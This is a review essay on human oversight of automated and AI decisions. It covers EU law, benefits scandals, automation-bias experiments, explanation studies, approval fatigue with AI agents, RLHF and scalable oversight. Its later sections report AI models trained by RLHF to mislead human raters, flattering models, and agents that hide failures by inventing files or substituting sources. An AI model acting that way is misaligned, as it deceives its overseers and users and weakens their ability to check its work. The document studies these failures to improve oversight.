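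The word "solely" in Article 22 gives organisations an incentive to add a token reviewer. If an employee clicks "approve" on every rejection that the software produces, the organisation can argue that a person made the decision and that the article doesn't apply. European data protection authorities have advised that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, but outsiders can rarely tell how much thought the employee gave to each decision.

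The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023 in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose software scores how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender that used these scores refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, this holds even if a person at the bank had real power to decide otherwise. They infer that a company could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

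The ruling shifts attention from whether a person was present to how much the machine's output determined the result, but it doesn't specify how strong that influence has to be. If a system is very accurate, judging its influence by how often reviewers disagree with it would push them to change correct answers just to show their independence. Some official guidance nevertheless treats near-constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated.

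Article 22 has not changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a separate package of data-law changes, also known as the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the rewrite from its first compromise text, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026 (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

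### Green's argument against relying on oversight

The best-known critique of such laws is Green's (2022) *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and tool manuals. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

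Green's argument starts from the evidence that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice, and have trouble telling the two apart. The requirement therefore makes faulty algorithms look safe without making them safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and fairness, but relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a tool has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that it needs to be good enough to justify any changes it does make.

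He argues that the requirement also moves blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who used it. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it. They would have to show that the decision is suitable for automation, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that people can oversee it effectively, ideally through experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who will use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. None of the policies he studied required testing people and the algorithm together before use.

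The first step is weaker than Green makes it sound. Evidence that reviewers often fail doesn't show that they add nothing, which would require comparing the results with and without them. Green cites a London trial of live facial recognition in which police greatly overestimated the system's accuracy. Fussey and Murray, who observed the trial for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019), found that officers judged 26 of 42 matches credible, while only eight of the 42 proved correct. The officers judged poorly, but they also rejected 16 matches, and without their review the police might have stopped those people too. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

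Some of his evidence shows that people make decisions worse. In several American jurisdictions, judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Dane County, though, always following the formula would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge. The value of review varies with the tool and the reviewer, so the general claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too broad.

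Green's conclusion requires only a weaker claim, however. If nobody knows in advance whether a given reviewer will help, it is reasonable to ask an agency to find out before it cites the reviewer as a safeguard. He does not want to remove human reviewers and let the algorithms run alone. He defines oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment on a particular prediction or decision, so his evidence has little bearing on the power to shut down a whole system.

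The second step rests on examples of officials using human discretion to defend doubtful tools. These examples don't show that the same agencies would have rejected the tools if the law had not mentioned oversight. Green's remedy also has a drawback, because it usually makes unaided human judgment the default without requiring officials who decide alone to prove that they decide well. Where an algorithm is better than the officials, a long approval process prolongs the worse decisions.

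### Two benefits scandals

Human reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lacked the information they needed. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that from 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for their risk of error or fraud, and that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. They knew the model had marked a family as high-risk, but the authority gave them no information about why.

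An official in that position can read the application, but can't tell whether the score reflects a missing document or the applicant's nationality. They may reasonably assume that the system has found something, and search until they find an irregularity. Article 14 addresses this failure by requiring that overseers understand a system and interpret its output. Those requirements would not have prevented the whole scandal, because the authority was also demanding that parents repay entire allowances over small mistakes, a policy that did not come from the model. We also don't know how often the reviewers cleared a flagged family, so we can't tell from this case how strongly the scores swayed them.

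Australia's Robodebt scheme, which critics of automated government often mention alongside the Dutch scandal, is poor evidence that human review fails, because the government had removed the review. Officials used to investigate when a welfare recipient's declared income didn't match tax records, for example by asking employers for details. From 2015 the government began to automate the process. Its system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated any gap between that average and the declared income as a likely debt unless the person could disprove it.

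Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's annual income across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and correctly declared no income while on benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight and so to have cheated. The government unlawfully raised debts against more than 400,000 people in this way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, regarded the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm.

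That gives some support to human checks, but not to every kind. An official who only checked the averaging arithmetic would have approved the same false debts. The older procedure worked better because it gathered payslips and other evidence that the calculation lacked.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the blame-shifting problem its usual name in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when a system they had little control over fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

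One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. Investigators emphasized the operators' errors, although the design of the controls had misled the operators. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but automation designed by others had left them unprepared.

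Elish chose cases that illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is. The idea also doesn't excuse every operator. In Tempe, both the operator and Uber were at fault. The useful question is how much control a person really had, including whether they had the time, information and authority to act.

This complicates one argument for oversight. Corrêa and colleagues count it as an advantage that a named person can answer for a decision, which a machine can't do. That is fair if the person could have decided differently. If an employer gives someone 500 cases a day and no explanation of the scores, naming that person as responsible mainly protects the employer.

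### Meaningful human control of weapons

The same dispute began earlier in the military and is more heated there. Campaigners against autonomous weapons began to demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force in about 2013, and the European Parliament adopted a report with a similar demand in 2021. Supporters want a person to remain responsible for each decision to kill. The phrase has attracted wide support partly because it is vague, and Green notes that there is no consensus on what it entails. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a target on a screen is in the loop, but many supporters would not call that control. American policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is at least as vague.

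Horowitz and Kahn tested how people handle such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants first judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI before deciding whether to change their answer. The experimenters varied how competent the adviser sounded.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias was greatest among those who knew a little, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected people's responses.

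The participants were members of the public answering a survey, with no lives at stake. Soldiers may be more resistant, as the West Point cadets were. The experiment also compared people who already differed in their knowledge, and they probably differed in other ways too. But if the pattern is causal, a short introduction to AI could turn a wary novice into an overconfident user. Such an introduction is also the cheapest way for an organisation to claim that its overseers understand the system.

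## What makes human review more reliable, and can it keep up with more capable AI?

The cheapest remedies for automation bias change the reviewer's situation without changing the system. An organisation can hold reviewers responsible, warn them, train them or add a second reviewer.

### Accountability

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some of 181 non-pilots accountable for their performance on a simulated flight task. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors, but those accountable for speed did not. This fits the view that people skip checks to save effort, since having to justify mistakes gives them a reason to check. It also suggests that employers won't reduce reviewers' errors by judging them on cases per hour.

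Accountability may help professionals less. In their cockpit study, Mosier and colleagues made some pilots formally accountable, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but this may be because conscientious pilots are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

Reviewers also need real control over the outcome. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, this means clinicians need to know the system and have the time, authority and practical means to challenge it.

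### Warnings, training and a second person

Skitka describes a further experiment in which 144 students did the simulated flight task alone or in pairs, with the second student in each pair also solving multiplication problems. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. Working in pairs did not make students less likely to miss those events or follow those instructions, perhaps because people put in less effort when they share a task. Neither displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction nor ordering students to verify each one made a difference.

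Teaching students about omission and commission errors worked somewhat better. Those students followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students given the ordinary briefing. But the teaching had no significant effect on missed events. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 48 pilots in *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001) and found that neither instruction nor a second crew member helped. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The students who were taught about these errors are only a partial exception, because they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

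People seem to change their behaviour more after seeing a system fail than after hearing that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) trained 23 engineering students on the simulated life-support system. They warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only about half saw it miss faults during training. In the test, 80% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the first fault that the aid missed, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses. For the second missed fault, the first group's rate fell to 22%, apparently because those students had now seen a failure too, while the other group's rate stayed at 18%.

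This experience did not help the students with a different kind of failure. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it, with little difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but both experiments suggest that training on one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. Trainers would therefore have to stage every kind of failure that matters. That is feasible for an aid with two functions, but much harder for a language model that can go wrong in ways nobody has listed.

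### Showing how confident the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display meant to help pilots decide, case by case, whether to follow an aid's advice. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw continually updated information about its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when that response wasn't working.

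This is one of the more encouraging results because the display helped pilots decide when to rely on the aid, rather than just making them more suspicious of it. But the display's usefulness depends on the system being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If the system is confidently wrong, the display steers reviewers away from the cases that most need checking.

### Explanations

An explanation can make an answer easier for a reviewer to check. Suppose an AI extracts an emissions figure from a 200-page company report. If it also gives the page and line, the reviewer can confirm the figure in seconds instead of searching the report. In the earlier inequality, *p* × *L* > *c*, the explanation reduces *c*, the effort of checking, so more checks become worthwhile.

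If the AI instead explains in a paragraph why the figure is plausible, the reviewer still has to search the report to check it. The explanation may also increase over-reliance by making the answer seem well founded. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They add that people rarely examine explanations in detail, and that explanations can be wrong.

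In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and scans. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points) and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

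The list made over-reliance worse. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list still gave it 63% of the time if the justification was correct and 80% if it wasn't. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time. The list was slightly longer than the reasoning, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, which discourages radiologists from considering anything else.

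They also argue that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors, but their figures give this only limited support. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, at 25% to 31%. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the bare diagnosis and 65% for the top diagnosis on the list. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a statistical model that allowed for this difference, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses across the 20 cases, so the rates of following wrong advice could easily shift with different cases.

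Explanations also don't guarantee that a person and an AI together will do better than the stronger of the two alone. A meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited in *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, found that such pairs do worse on average. In the radiology study, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three versions with 199 people on a nutrition task. Depending on the version, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the AI's answer, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.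 The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

A medical trial published in November 2026 found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

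Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers, those who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI 48% of the time. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate as the AI deteriorated. Answering first is meant to make people think for themselves, and they did, but they then often switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

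Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their own initial answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

The trial doesn't show that the method never works. In the last block, the researchers also paired sound from one recording with images from another, so they can't tell how much of the result came from that mismatch. The AI's collapse was also unusually fast and complete. Answering first may have a drawback even when the AI is good. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. But answering first also gives people practice at the task and leaves a record that an organisation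 can use to see how often its reviewers abandon right answers.

### AI agents and approval fatigue

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, such as editing files, running code or making payments, and many ask the user to approve the risky ones. Mitchell and colleagues argue that these requests wear people out. Users have to judge each step, keep track of the agent's plan and anticipate what might go wrong, all while doing their own work. After many harmless requests, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both describe this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Attackers could exploit it by flooding a reviewer with requests or giving a harmful action a harmless-looking summary.

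*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. Suppose one of an agent's 300 actions is harmful. If the agent asks for approval every time, the harmful action always reaches the reviewer, but a tired reviewer might reject it only 20% of the time. If a filter instead forwards the five riskiest-looking actions, it might include the harmful one 60% of the time, and a fresh reviewer might reject it in 90% of those cases. The filter and reviewer together would then stop the harmful action 54% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the gain depends on the filter, because the reviewer never sees the harmful actions it fails to forward.

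Mitchell and colleagues' second concern is that using agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, which extends Bainbridge's argument about industrial automation. Newcomers who delegate a task may never learn to do it well enough to recognise a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies of experienced programmers who grow distant from the code they have to review. Some treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

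The evidence for lasting skill loss among people who oversee agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues draw on older research on automation, studies of other uses of AI, and users' own accounts. To critics who might reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. This difference is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt to agents, but it doesn't show that they will fail to.

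They propose several changes for developers and the organisations that use agents:

- Limit what an agent may do without approval, and let it act freely within those limits so that it asks less often.
- Group related actions so that the reviewer can judge a finished piece of work, and have software check whatever doesn't need human judgment.
- Ask for the reviewer's own view before showing the agent's recommendation on important decisions.
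- Schedule breaks and rotations, and have people regularly do the work without AI.
- Separate the reviewer from whoever benefits from approval, and drop targets that reward speed.
- Plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewer misses.

Mitchell and colleagues didn't test these changes as a package, and the heart-sound trial is a reason not to rely on the third. Breaks, rotations and planted errors don't depend on tired reviewers noticing their own fatigue. Planted errors also directly measure whether someone catches mistakes. Approval rates and review times are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it. All such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could misuse the data.

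### Errors that a reviewer cannot find

Breaks and incentives help reviewers who could find an error but don't look, but not those who couldn't find it however hard they looked, such as a manager who has to approve a program in a language they can't read. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat error detection as depending on whether the error is detectable and whether the overseer can identify it. They accept that human oversight may sometimes be impossible.

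Other people may still find an error that the individual reviewer can't. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others look for patterns across many cases. A physician who hears one heart sound at a time may not notice that an AI has begun to miss murmurs. A hospital that tracks how often the AI reports an abnormality could notice a sudden drop and investigate before anyone knows which patients the AI got wrong. This works for faults that change the statistics, but it may miss a rare error in a single important decision.

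### When training rewards answers that look right

The limits of human judgment also affect AI training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgments, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. This rewards answers that raters approve of, which can include wrong answers that look right.

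Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that raters approve, and *w* the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

*a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *w*.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is 65%. If the wrong answers become more persuasive and raters approve 70% of them, the approval rate rises to 80%, although the model is no more accurate. To reach 80% through accuracy alone, the model would have to raise its share of right answers from 50% to 80%. If persuasion is easier to learn than accuracy, training will tend to favour persuasion, even if nobody intended to build a deceptive model.

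Wen and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long passages or programs it had written. RLHF made the model better at convincing people, but not at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The same people might have caught many of these errors with more time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can't check thoroughly, which is common, and the effect doesn't require an AI that is beyond human understanding.

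Later research reviewed by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that human approval is also a poor guide outside the laboratory. People prefer and trust flattering models, which validate users more often than other people would. In real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, users gave favourable ratings to some exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Researchers have also found agents hiding failures by making up files or substituting sources when the requested ones were unavailable. These findings show how training on human ratings could reward such behaviour, but they don't establish that the training caused it.

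Mitchell and colleagues warn that approval fatigue could contribute to this process. If developers count a tired user's approval as a success, they may train agents to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Users would then check even less, making their approvals even less reliable for training. No one has yet shown this whole loop in practice. Developers could guard against it by comparing approvals with an independent check of whether the work was correct.

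### Using AI to check AI

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems that may outperform people at the task being supervised. Many proposals use AI to help the human evaluator. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's output, and debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Both aim to turn a hard judgment into an easier one. For example, a reviewer who can't tell whether a long program works may be able to confirm a critic's claim that it crashes when a customer's name contains an apostrophe. In a debate, each side has a reason to expose the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge can concentrate on it.

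This is the same benefit that a good explanation brings, and it has the same limit. If reviewers can't check the critic's claims, they have to decide whether to trust it. They may reject a sound answer because the critic wrongly objects to it (a commission error) or accept a bad one because the critic raises no objection (an omission error). A debate can also mislead a judge who finds the wrong side more persuasive. A person and an AI work best together if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose judgment to use in a given case. A critic built from the same model as the system it checks may miss the same errors.

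The evidence so far is limited. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the support for debate as mainly theoretical. Training an AI to evaluate each step of another model's reasoning has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a step often has a verifiable answer, but much of an agent's work has no such answer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

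Researchers can test how well a reviewer and an AI assistant find errors together by planting some in the work they check. This is possible even when the reviewer couldn't check the work alone, because the researchers know where the planted errors are. But the test only measures how well the pair finds the kinds of error that people think to plant, and a highly capable model may make other kinds.
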